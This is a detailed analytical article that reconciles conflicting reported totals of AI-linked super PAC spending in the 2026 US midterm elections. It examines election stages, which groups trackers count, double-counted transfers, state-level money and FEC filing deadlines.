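Citation Needed counted $16.5 million that the Leading the Future network had spent supporting candidates by early July, nearly all of it before the general-election campaign began. The Intercept's figure for general-election races implies a higher estimate of primary spending. If the network had spent only $7.4 million on those races, about $22 million of the $29.5 million Newsweek reported was for earlier contests. The higher estimate is probably closer, since the July count misses every primary held later in the summer.

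Both estimates of primary spending are larger than the gap between the two totals, so the stage of the election could explain all of it. But subtracting primary spending from Newsweek's total leaves it $2 million to $8 million below CNBC's. CNBC must therefore have counted general election spending that these estimates leave out, most likely by other groups.

Because Newsweek left out the Bores race, the two outlets' totals also look closer than they should. If Newsweek had counted the money spent against Bores, its total would be almost $23 million higher than CNBC's.

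These estimates assume that Newsweek's pro-AI groups were mainly the Leading the Future network. The table above supports that assumption, but Newsweek didn't publish its list.

### Runoffs and special elections

Sorting payments by stage also takes some judgment. The FEC's form has boxes for "primary", "general" and "other", the last with space for the filer to write a description. Filers usually mark runoffs and special elections as "other", so a count that uses only the first two boxes would miss them.

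Some of these payments are easy to classify. In June, American Mission paid $111,136 and $88,913 to support Julia Letlow in a Republican runoff for a Louisiana Senate seat, according to Citation Needed. That runoff chose the party's nominee, so it makes sense to count it with the primaries. Clay Fuller's runoff in Georgia is harder to classify because it chose a member of Congress, as a general election does, but took place months before November.

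The Ohio Senate race between Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown was a special election, but voters decided it on November 3, the same day as the general election. Leaving it out of a general-election total would omit the race in which AI skeptics spent the most against a candidate.

Sorting by date doesn't separate primary spending from general election spending. On July 2, American Mission paid $252,901 to support Kevin Hern in the general election for an Oklahoma Senate seat. Eight days earlier, it had paid for ads in an Arizona primary. Some candidates also received money at both stages. Citation Needed gives $1,116,688 for Think Big's support of Torres, which combines the primary and the general election, as does the figure for Barry Moore.

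American Mission's spending on Fuller, its runoff spending on Tom Sell in Texas and the two June payments for Letlow total about $1.5 million, only a tenth of the gap between the Newsweek and CNBC tallies. Adding all of the Torres money brings the total to $2.6 million.

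## Which groups count as AI-linked

Newsweek's pro-AI total, excluding the primaries, is smaller than CNBC's October figure, so CNBC probably counted groups that Newsweek left out of that total. CNBC didn't name its groups, but other organizations that tally AI money have explained which groups they included and whether they combined the pro-AI and pro-regulation camps.

### How the trackers choose

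Molly White has given the fullest account of how to decide which groups count. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, began in 2024 as Follow the Crypto and at first covered only cryptocurrency money. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, White counts companies that build or deploy AI models, companies that provide data center infrastructure, and funds that substantially back either. A company must also have made significant contributions that appear in FEC records. Google and Oracle are included even though AI is only part of their business. Individuals count if they are executives, senior employees or major investors whose gifts seem connected to their role. White describes these as judgment calls and invites readers to report omissions.

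Those rules classify donors. White identified groups of committees by looking for shared staff, donors and goals in FEC filings, transfer records and news reports, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Networks*.

The site therefore has two counts, one of money going to AI-aligned committees and one of money coming from people and companies with large AI interests. An AI executive's gift to an ordinary party committee belongs only in the second. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* also lists races where AI companies or executives gave directly to a candidate and no tracked super PAC spent money. In Alaska, for example, Senator Dan Sullivan received $231,300 in direct gifts. The site's figures for supporting and opposing candidates instead measure the tracked super PACs' independent expenditures. A reporter who quotes an "AI money" figure from the site needs to check which of these it measures.

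Transformer classifies super PACs by their policy goals, labeling each one "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety" regardless of who funds it. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) similarly classifies groups by their stated positions on state and federal AI rules. It covers 17 PACs and draws on tax records as well as FEC data, which suggests that some of them work mainly in state politics.

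The narrowest list is on AI Money Watch, a site run by the advocacy group Demand Progress. The site follows only Leading the Future, Common Dreams reported.

OpenSecrets uses the category "AI-focused super PACs", and its figures give some idea of which groups that includes. Michigan Public reported a total of $43.3 million, with $23.5 million from the Leading the Future network and $16.6 million from Public First's. Chris Larsen's super PAC You Can Push Back, at nearly $2 million, probably accounts for most of the remaining $3.2 million.

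Newsweek's labels, "booster" and "skeptic", came without a list of groups.

Four totals from the early summer show how much the choice of groups matters:

| Source | Groups counted | Total spent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | 17 PACs | More than $54 million | June 12 |
| Michigan Public, citing OpenSecrets | AI-focused super PACs | $43.3 million | Just before June 23 |
| Rogelberg, citing Transformer | AI-related super PACs | More than $50 million | June 26 |
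| Tech Influence Watch | The two main networks | $45.5 million | Early July |

The Tech Oversight Project's total is the highest and has the earliest date, even though the networks spent heavily in the last days before the New York primary on June 23. The project must therefore have counted groups, or kinds of spending, that the other tallies left out.

### Adding the camps together

The June 26 figures in the table come from the Fortune article *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections. Pro-innovation groups accounted for $22 million of that and pro-safety groups for nearly $28 million. Writers using the same data could therefore report $22 million, $28 million or $50 million, depending on what they meant by AI money.

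Based on the separate figures, the pro-safety side appears to have been outspending its rival nationally, but its lead came entirely from one Manhattan primary. Rogelberg also reported that pro-safety groups had spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores in that race, while Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Outside it, pro-innovation groups had spent about $14 million and pro-safety groups about $9 million.

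By November 6 the pro-safety side was further ahead. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, cites Transformer's tracker for a total of $72.3 million, with $44.4 million pro-safety and $27.9 million pro-innovation. A day earlier, Stan had reported $79 million, using White's tracker.

Transformer's figure of $27.9 million looks low. Tech Influence Watch put the Leading the Future network's spending at $24.7 million in early July, and The Intercept counted another $7.4 million for general-election races by October 26, which makes about $32 million for one network before any last-minute ads. Transformer's tracker may have been missing a committee or some late filings. Gage notes a similar gap for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Transformer showed $3.2 million from the network supporting Graham, while press reports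 gave $4.8 million.

Gage mainly objects that the tracker's two labels are too few. The pro-safety total combines the Public First network with groups that Gage calls AI populists. Public First's backers fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic and want both parties to take up the issue. The populists care more about who controls AI, and they want Democrats to campaign against the industry's money. Even the separate totals include groups that wanted different election results. Public First's network spent to elect Republicans such as Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, while one populist group spent only against Republicans.

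### The smaller groups

Guardrails Alliance is the better known of the two populist super PACs. Constantin (*Guardrails Alliance*, 2026) described it at its June launch as a $5 million effort by tech workers and unions. According to Gage, its backers include AI industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It wants stronger AI rules and says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic".

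Guardrails Alliance's first general-election ads came in October. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group would spend $1.2 million against Republicans Aaron Flint of Montana and Jay Feely of Arizona and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. Leading the Future had backed all three. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Guardrails Alliance also spent $612,000 opposing Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican. Both Transformer and White track the group.

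The other populist group, Tomorrow Together, launched in September. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) reported on October 13 that the group was spending $4 million against four vulnerable House Republicans. Ten days later, the group added $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026). Gage says the populist groups' money comes from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and includes both groups in Transformer's pro-safety total.

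Whether You Can Push Back counts as AI-linked depends on whether a tracker classifies groups by donor or by cause. A tracker that went by donor would call this crypto money, because Larsen co-founded the crypto company Ripple. But White says the PAC focuses mainly on AI regulation. Besides its $3.3 million for Bores, it spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat, in a primary, by White's count. White treats Rutinel's victory in November as one for the "AI safety" faction, and Gage lists the PAC as an ally of Public First. Both classify the PAC by its cause, which seems right because the ads supported candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, and nothing in White's account suggests that crypto was the reason for them.

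Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group on the pro-AI side. White lists about $2.1 million from it for four Republican Senate candidates: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa and $81,000 for Marshall in Kansas. The Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Gage calls the group an ally of Leading the Future but cites White's figures for it, not Transformer's, possibly because Transformer doesn't track it. If so, the omission would explain about a third of the $6.7 million difference between the two trackers' post-election totals.

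Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that David Sacks supports, could be the largest of the smaller groups or have almost no effect on a tally, depending on whether the tally includes nonprofit money that isn't reported to the FEC. It has pledged around $100 million, more than White's total for all AI super PACs. But White doesn't aim to track such money unless it involves a committee already on the list, and Newsweek left such nonprofits out.

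### Fairshake and the crypto money

The crypto super PAC Fairshake has much closer ties to Leading the Future than You Can Push Back does. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesperson, also helps run Leading the Future, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has spent heavily on both crypto and AI politics. White cites these links as the reason for tracking the two industries together, and writes that their PACs increasingly appear to coordinate their spending.

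There is a good case for counting crypto groups as AI-linked if the question is how a small set of technology investors spends money in elections. It doesn't work as a measure of spending about AI, because crypto has its own legislation and its own political allies and opponents. Crypto spending is also large enough to obscure the AI spending in a combined total. White counted more than $64 million in crypto money supporting Husted and opposing the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, in the Ohio Senate race alone, compared with the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate races in the cycle.

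Combined totals are therefore much larger than anything CNBC or Newsweek published:

- White put crypto and AI spending in the midterms at $250 million. If $79 million of that came from AI groups, about $171 million was crypto money.
- The Nation (2026) reported in May that super PACs funded by the two industries had amassed more than $321 million, which is a measure of fundraising.
- Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* adds other technology companies and online betting firms, for a total of $294 million. This covers what corporations paid to influence federal elections, largely through gifts to super PACs.

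CNBC's October figure of $15 million almost certainly excludes Fairshake. According to White, the Fairshake network spent $13.5 million in the general election against Dan Osborn, an independent Senate candidate in Nebraska. That race alone would account for nearly all of CNBC's total.

### Is pro-regulation money industry money?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as one industry, which it defines as AI-focused companies and their investors, executives and other stakeholders. It finds that OpenAI's president, Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Anthropic and others together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms.

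The argument for this approach is that all these donors have a financial interest in how Congress regulates AI. Anthropic would have to follow the rules that Public First wants, but it might also gain from them if they were harder on its competitors. Tech Influence Watch notes that critics have accused the company of promoting policies that would help its business. Micah Lasher, who won the New York primary, took a similar view of the two sides in his victory speech, telling "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

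One argument against including Public First is that most readers will assume "AI industry spending" was meant to get the industry lighter rules. Public First itself uses "AI industry" in this sense. After the election, it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its largest known donor is a leading AI company. Including its ads in a total labeled "AI industry spending" would count money for stricter regulation as part of the campaign against it.

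It is also unclear whether AI companies paid for any of Public First's ads, because Anthropic donated to the network's nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

Unlike a company's donation, an employee's donation isn't necessarily made on the employer's behalf, and may go against the employer's wishes. Axios reported that Defending Our Values PAC, Public First's Republican arm, had received between $1,000 and $100,000 each from a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. Counting those workers' own donations as industry money would combine both sides of that dispute in one total.

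White's rule for individuals is sensible because it includes executives, senior employees and major investors but not everyone who works in the field. Such a rule would count Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First PAC as industry money, but not a junior programmer's gift to Guardrails Alliance. An "AI industry" total can reasonably include the Public First network, with a note about its aims, but not Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together, whose money comes largely from workers, unions and party donors. OpenSecrets' term, "AI-focused", fits all of these groups without implying who funded them.

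### Testing CNBC's total against The Intercept's

By October 26, The Intercept had counted $8.5 million in general-election spending by the two main networks, compared with CNBC's count of nearly $15 million six days earlier. A later cut-off date can't lower a total, so the two outlets must have counted different groups or different kinds of money.

An undercount by The Intercept wouldn't fully explain the difference. Even if Leading the Future's network had spent all of its roughly $10 million for the general election by October 20, that plus Public First's $1.1 million would total about $11.1 million, almost $4 million short of CNBC's figure. CNBC's July analysis covered only the two biggest AI committees, so its October analysis probably used a longer list.

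Public First's network reported no general-election spending until a few days before October 26, so most of its $1.1 million probably came too late for CNBC. That leaves Leading the Future's $7.4 million as the starting point, and the smaller groups as the obvious place to look for the rest:

| Group | General-election spending | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | $7.4 million | Spending by October 26 |
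| Tomorrow Together, four House races | $4 million | Campaign reported October 13 |
| Alliance for a Better Future, four Senate races | About $2.1 million | Spending listed November 4 |
| Guardrails Alliance, three House races | $1.2 million | Plan announced October 7 |
| **Total** | **About $14.7 million** | |

This total is very close to "nearly $15 million", but the real total for these four groups on October 20 was probably lower. Two of the amounts are for campaigns that the groups may not have finished paying for by then. The other two cover periods that end after that date, and some of Alliance for a Better Future's money may have gone to primaries. Other spending, such as Guardrails Alliance's ads against Buckhout, could make up the difference.

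Rouhandeh found that AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans, which provides a partial check. Nearly all of it must have been general-election money, because the Public First network had spent only $98,000 against Republicans by early July, Tomorrow Together didn't exist until September, and Guardrails Alliance bought its first general-election ads in October. Based on The Intercept's figure for Public First, no more than about $1.1 million of the $9 million came from that network, so at least $7.9 million came from groups that The Intercept didn't count.

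That is more than the $6.5 million difference between CNBC's and The Intercept's tallies, but it includes Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million against Husted and Marshall, which became public on October 23, three days after CNBC's cut-off. Without that spending, about $5.4 million remains. Adding this and Alliance for a Better Future's $2.1 million to Leading the Future's $7.4 million gives $14.9 million. Newsweek's data, which Rouhandeh took from FEC filings, therefore contain enough spending by other groups to account for most of the difference. They don't independently confirm the table, since much of the $5.4 million paid for the same ads by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance.

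Other explanations are possible. CNBC may have used figures from an advertising tracker, which can include airtime that a group has reserved but not yet used. It may also have counted ads that mention a candidate without asking for votes, or put some runoff spending under the general election. White's figure of nearly $4.1 million for Graham covers both a primary runoff and the general election. It is about $1.8 million more than The Intercept's general-election amount, though some of that difference could be late spending.

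A longer list of groups is still the simplest explanation for the difference, because the extra groups existed, were spending in October and had roughly the amount of money needed to account for it. But this is an inference, and a writer who uses it should say that CNBC hasn't named the groups.

If the inference is right, about $5 million of CNBC's $15 million total, or a third, paid for attacks by groups that want stricter AI rules and don't rely on AI companies for their money. Calling the whole total "AI industry spending" would then be wrong, and subtracting it from Newsweek's pro-AI figure would be misleading. Only about $9.5 million of it, from Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future, would be pro-AI, so the gap between the two outlets' pro-AI totals would grow from $14.5 million to about $20 million.

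## Which kinds of money are included

CNBC reported nearly $15 million in AI industry spending on races, and Newsweek reported more than $29 million. Other coverage put AI money in the midterms at "hundreds of millions" of dollars, but those larger figures mostly count what groups had raised or promised.

### Raised, pledged and spent

Tech Oversight Project's page on AI super PACs lists both the money raised and the money spent, and in mid-June the amount raised was more than four times the amount spent. The page's introduction refers to executives "pouring hundreds of millions of dollars" into super PACs and nonprofits that don't name their donors. That is true of the donations, but a reader could easily take it to mean spending on ads. Axios was more precise in late June when it wrote that industry-backed groups had spent a year raising hundreds of millions.

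Three sources published both figures in the summer of 2026:

| Source | Raised | Spent | Share spent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | More than $237 million | More than $54 million | 23% | June 12 |
| CNBC | More than $200 million | At least $44 million | 22% | End of June |
| Jenkins, citing Tech Influence Watch | $107 million | $55.5 million | 52% | Mid-August |

Fundraising totals are harder to compare than spending totals. The spending totals are fairly close together, but the highest fundraising total is more than twice the lowest, even though the lowest is the most recent. CNBC's figure came from the groups themselves and included a nonprofit, Public First Action, while Tech Influence Watch uses FEC records, which don't show everything a nonprofit has raised.

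Leading the Future also announced far more money than its filings showed. The group had announced $100 million by October 2025, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). That figure rose to more than $125 million by February 2026 and more than $140 million for the whole network by April. Its FEC filings showed only $50.1 million raised in 2025, Axios noted in February. The super PAC raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported, which brings the total to $75.1 million.

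Some of the difference may be money that donors gave directly to other parts of the network, and some was probably money they had only promised. If Leading the Future's announcements included the planned second gift of $25 million that Greg Brockman withdrew, they overstated what the group received.

The $125 million in donations listed in the Campaign Legal Center's complaint probably counts the same $50 million twice, once under Andreessen Horowitz's name and once under its founders' names, though the list does seem to support the higher figure. The complaint lists $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each of its two founders. Gage, citing FEC data, lists only the founders' $25 million each and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman. With the $100,000 from Perplexity, those gifts come to $75.1 million, exactly the amount in the filings.

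The cash balances also fit the lower figure of $75.1 million. By Koltai's count, Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million by early November, which would leave about $23 million. Gage says the network ended the cycle with more than $20 million unspent. If the super PAC had received $125 million, it would have had about $73 million left, and it is doubtful that it still held well over half of its money in November.

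The network's independent expenditures were even smaller, at about $32 million by late October, less than a quarter of the $140 million it had announced.

Pledges are even less reliable as a guide to spending. About two weeks after Innovation Council Action pledged $100 million, Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that the Innovation Council, a super PAC linked to the same White House adviser, David Sacks, had started with no money and had not yet spent any. It may have spent money later, but a headline total that included the pledge would have counted $100 million, more than six times CNBC's October total, before the super PAC had spent anything.

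*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites another nine-figure number from October, the Wesleyan Media Project's $137 million. That figure covers spending on campaign ads made with AI, not the AI industry's spending on the midterms.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Even a writer who uses only FEC records can get a total that is far too high, because committees report transfers to each other as well as payments for ads. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, Axios reported. Suppose that each affiliate then spends its $10 million on ads for candidates and on nothing else:

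| Transaction | All outgoings | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future gives money to Think Big | $10 million | $0 |
| Leading the Future gives money to American Mission | $10 million | $0 |
| Think Big buys ads | $10 million | $10 million |
| American Mission buys ads | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$40 million** | **$20 million** |

Voters would see $20 million worth of ads. Each filing would be accurate, but adding them together would count the same money twice. Fundraising totals can be inflated in the same way. Leading the Future would report $20 million from its donors, and the affiliates would report $20 million from Leading the Future, so adding the two would show $40 million raised.

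Public First's money can pass through more organizations. If the $1 million that its nonprofit gave to Public First PAC then went to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent it on ads, counting all three payments would give $3 million. In the second quarter, Public First PAC passed on $3.3 million of the roughly $3.4 million it raised, according to Axios.

Adding Leading the Future's $52 million in disbursements to the roughly $35 million that trackers show in independent expenditures by its two main affiliates gives a total of about $87 million. Removing the $40 million that Leading the Future transferred to those affiliates leaves about $47 million. About $12 million of that is Leading the Future's other disbursements, such as $3 million that it sent to American Mission Florida for state politics. Only the affiliates' $35 million belongs in a tally of independent expenditures in federal races.

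The $40 million in transfers is more than either CNBC's October total or Newsweek's pro-AI total, so neither outlet can have counted all of it. Differences in the kinds of money counted also do little to explain why CNBC's total was lower than Newsweek's. Newsweek counted only independent expenditures, a narrow measure. If CNBC also counted other spending, such as issue ads, removing it would widen the gap.

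### Axios's $48 million

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 14 that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races during the cycle. About two weeks later, Newsweek published a total of $21 million for skeptic groups.

Axios said a new analysis had been shared with it exclusively but didn't name who produced it, so readers can't check the method or tell whether the source had a stake in the result. The figure still got attention, and International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) covered the same kind of giving the next day. It is more accurate to attribute the $48 million to an unnamed source's analysis than to Axios's own count.

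The total includes donations from individual researchers, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety organization. Curi also describes Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who had donated to Democrats and Republicans open to taking AI risks seriously. This suggests the analysis counted gifts to candidates' own campaigns, although Curi gives no separate amount for them. Newsweek's figures cover spending by outside groups.

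The total also includes Guardrails Alliance. Curi reports that the group's super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million, but doesn't make clear whether the analysis counted the money raised or only the money spent.

These choices could account for the $27 million difference from Newsweek's total, though this reconstruction is rough. The largest part is the $17 million to $19 million that groups spent supporting Alex Bores, which Newsweek seems to have left out. Adding it to Newsweek's $21 million gives $38 million to $40 million, with $8 million to $10 million still to explain. The remainder would be somewhat larger if Newsweek's total included ads that ran after Axios's article.

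Guardrails Alliance could account for most of that. Its reported ad campaigns total about $2.1 million, so counting everything it had raised would add about $9.6 million. If so, the $48 million total includes both money raised and money spent, but this is only a guess.

A separate tally also suggests that the analysis counted more than independent expenditures. According to Gage, Transformer's total for pro-safety super PACs was $44.4 million on November 6, which is $3.6 million less than Axios's figure from three weeks earlier. During those weeks, Tomorrow Together announced $2.5 million in new ads and Public First reported its first $1.1 million for the general election. If Transformer's total includes both, at least $7 million of Axios's $48 million was money that Transformer didn't count.

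Direct donations probably explain only part of the difference. In the spring, Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed AI company employees' donations to campaigns. "Hard money" goes to a campaign, which can spend it on staff, rallies or whatever else it needs. Through March, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 in 302 donations, and OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 in 162. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, and Scott Wiener, a Democrat running for the House in California, received more than $110,000.

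Those sums are unusually large for direct donations, but they total only about $1.2 million, compared with the $25 million that AI super PACs had spent by then. Federal limits make it hard for direct donations to catch up. One person may give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so reaching $10 million would take more than 1,400 donations of the full $7,000. Axios's total covers more donors than the staff of two companies, and their giving presumably grew after March, so direct donations may still have added a few million dollars.

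Donations to super PACs have no such limit, and they raise the problem of double counting again. If the analysis included both AI company employees' gifts to Public First PAC and the ads those gifts helped pay for, it counted some of the money twice.

Counts of employee donations are also uncertain. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer groups donors by the employer named in each FEC record, but those records can be out of date. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from a person who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Such counts also miss small donations, because the FEC doesn't list donors individually until their gifts reach $200.

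Newsweek's $21 million is therefore a low estimate of what skeptic groups spent on ads, while Axios's $48 million is a broad estimate of the money on the pro-regulation side. The $27 million difference doesn't show that spending changed over those two weeks.

### What federal spending totals leave out

Tallies of independent expenditures in federal races leave out a large amount of political activity, including issue ads and state campaigns.

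Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, is one example. In October 2025, Axios reported, its organizers planned to spend millions on a campaign for federal AI regulation, and the group appeared ready to target politicians who wanted states to write their own rules. A tally like Newsweek's won't include the cost of any issue ads the group ran.

On the other side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given Public First Action nothing beyond its first $20 million. By mid-August Jenkins put Anthropic's total at $40 million, so the second $20 million must have arrived in between. If Public First Action has followed Anthropic's ban on using the money in elections, a tally of election spending should include none of the $40 million, which is more than Newsweek's pro-AI total.

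The $24.3 million that Public First Action gave to its super PACs is less than a third of the $80 million it says it had raised by June. The nonprofit may have spent the rest on issue ads, lobbying or staff, or may not have spent it yet. Counting the full $80 million as election spending would be wrong, but the FEC totals don't include everything the group does to influence the debate.

State races are the other large omission. By August more than $20 million in AI money had gone into them, mostly from Meta and Google, according to figures from the Tech Oversight Project that Jenkins cites. That is more than CNBC counted for all general-election races for Congress two months later. The published amounts for particular groups mix plans with spending:

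| State-level money | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's super PACs, in states including California, Illinois and Texas | $65 million | Planned spending |
| California Leads, backed by Meta and Google | $10 million | Size of the super PAC |
| Leading the Future, for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race | $5 million | Pledge |
| Leading the Future, for Ty Masterson in the Kansas governor's race | $800,000 | Spending |

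Meta's planned $65 million is more than the $55.5 million that AI-focused PACs had spent in all federal races by mid-August. But the two figures can't simply be added, because little more than $20 million in total AI money had reached state races by then.

State spending doesn't always follow the divisions seen in Congress. In the Florida race, Public First ran ads for Donalds too, citing his apparent opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws. Jenkins found that Leading the Future had also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, though most of its work was in congressional races.

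A tally limited to House and Senate races would miss AI-linked spending on state contests. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, described an ad campaign by a new group linked to the AI industry in the Democratic primary for attorney general.

### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's two main affiliates route nearly all their spending through the two Delaware-registered companies that the Campaign Legal Center calls shells. American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's October analysis.

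When the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint in May, the amounts were much smaller, at just over $10 million according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Lantern had received 96.8% of Think Big's disbursements, and Summit Ridge had received 94.4% of American Mission's, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*.

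The Campaign Legal Center argues that two companies with no public presence, formed only weeks before the ads began, could hardly have provided such a wide range of services themselves. It also argues that federal law required the super PACs to name the firms that did. It suggests those firms may have wanted to avoid criticism for working with opponents of AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party.

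The evidence is circumstantial, since the group infers that there are hidden vendors from the companies' age and the variety of their work. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal. As of late October, the FEC couldn't settle the matter because it lacked the quorum to act on complaints.

The dispute is about who was paid, so the spending totals are the same whichever side is right. In a July filing, the super PAC American Mission (2026) reported paying Summit Ridge $48,951.63 for text messages and $7,500 for media production in a Wyoming race. If the FEC made American Mission name the firm that sent the messages, the filing would list a different recipient for the same amount.

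The payments to the two companies, which total $38.7 million, also can't be added to the network's ad spending, because they already include the cost of the ads. The total is about $3.6 million more than the independent expenditures the trackers show for the two super PACs, so it can't replace a count of those expenditures either. The companies also billed for consulting, so some of the difference probably paid for work that the super PACs didn't have to report as spending for or against a candidate.

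## Filing deadlines and cut-off dates

CNBC's October count was dated October 20. Newsweek published its analysis ten days later without giving a cut-off date, but Rouhandeh attributed the figure for Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, to "recent Q3" filings, which cover activity through September 30. Newsweek's data could therefore end almost three weeks before CNBC's or up to ten days after.

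### What was public on a given day

A super PAC's periodic reports, filed on fixed dates, list everything it raised and spent, while its 24-hour and 48-hour reports list only independent expenditures. Most dates in the table come from the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* and *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*.

| Filing | Who files | Spending covered | Deadline |
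|---|---|---|---|
| October quarterly report | Quarterly filers | Through September 30 | October 15 |
| October monthly report | Monthly filers | Through September 30 | October 20 |
| Pre-election report | Monthly filers, and quarterly filers with new general-election spending | October 1–14 | October 22 |
| Post-election report | Everyone | Through November 23 | December 3 |
| 48-hour notice | Anyone spending $10,000 or more on a race | Ads first shown by October 14 | Second day after the ad appears |
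| 24-hour notice | Anyone spending $1,000 or more on a race | Ads first shown October 15 to November 1 | Day after the ad appears |

Committees add up their spending on each race to see whether they have reached a reporting threshold, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. Ads for one candidate count together with ads against the opponent. In September, spending $6,000 to support Graham and $4,000 to oppose the Democrat, Annie Andrews, would together have required a notice. Committees count primary and general-election spending separately. Contracts that a committee has signed but not yet paid also count toward the threshold, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports*.

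The deadline for a quick notice depends on when the public first sees the ad, not when the committee pays for it. American Mission paid $250,000 for pro-Fuller media on March 31, two days before the public saw it. The payment would not have appeared in the FEC's records on April 1, but a reporter who checked a week later and counted payments made through April 1 would have included it.

Ads that first appear on November 2 or 3 fall outside both notice periods, so a committee can wait until December to disclose them.

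Without the quick notices, the public would know little about the end of a campaign until it was over. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump and isn't an AI group, paid out $170.7 million between October 15 and November 23, which was 36% of what it had paid out in 2026 by then. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) didn't reach the FEC until the evening of December 3.

Super PACs file either quarterly or monthly and may switch schedules once a year, according to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*. Leading the Future appears to file quarterly. On June 4, Transformer showed its fundraising and spending only through March 31, but a monthly filer would have reported April's figures by May 20. The network's newer super PAC, Building the Future, probably files quarterly too. On December 1, Transformer showed its periodic figures only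 through September 30, but a monthly filer would have had to submit a pre-election report covering activity through October 14.

There is less evidence about how often the other committees filed. Axios reported second-quarter figures for both networks, which suggests they filed quarterly. Their schedule makes little difference to the October tallies, because quarterly and monthly filers had the same September 30 cut-off and the same deadlines after that.

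### An advertisement bought on October 16

Suppose a super PAC signs a $200,000 contract on Friday, October 16, for television ads supporting a Senate candidate, and the ads first air on Monday, October 19. The PAC then has until 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on October 20 to file a 24-hour notice.

| Source of the count | Does it include the $200,000? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly reports due October 15 | No |
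| Quick notices downloaded at noon on October 20 | Only if the PAC filed early |
| Quick notices for ads shown through October 20, downloaded later | Yes |
| Pre-election reports due October 22 | No |
| Quick notices downloaded on October 30 | Yes |
| Post-election reports due December 3 | Yes |

"As of October 20" could describe either the second row or the third. The two usually differ by about a day of spending, which can matter late in a campaign.

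Small changes in when the ad aired would affect whether a tally included it. If it first aired on October 21, a tally as of October 20 would normally leave it out, even though the PAC had signed the contract four days earlier. If the PAC delayed the ad until November 2, the public might not learn of the spending until December.

If a PAC bought an ad on October 13 and first showed it on October 16, the purchase and the first showing would fall in different reporting periods. Under the form's instructions (FEC, 2016), the PAC would first list the cost as a debt, so someone who looked only at the independent expenditures in the pre-election report would miss it.

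### The dates behind the two totals

The newest periodic reports available on October 20 covered activity only through September 30. CNBC could therefore count October spending only from quick notices filed with the FEC or from an outside source such as an advertising tracker.

CNBC's total probably included October spending, although its wording could also mean that it used the reports available on October 20, which covered spending only through September. Guardrails Alliance bought its first general-election ads in October, Public First's network had barely started, and Building the Future didn't begin running ads until the middle of the month, according to Citation Needed. It therefore seems unlikely that general-election spending had reached nearly $15 million by the end of September.

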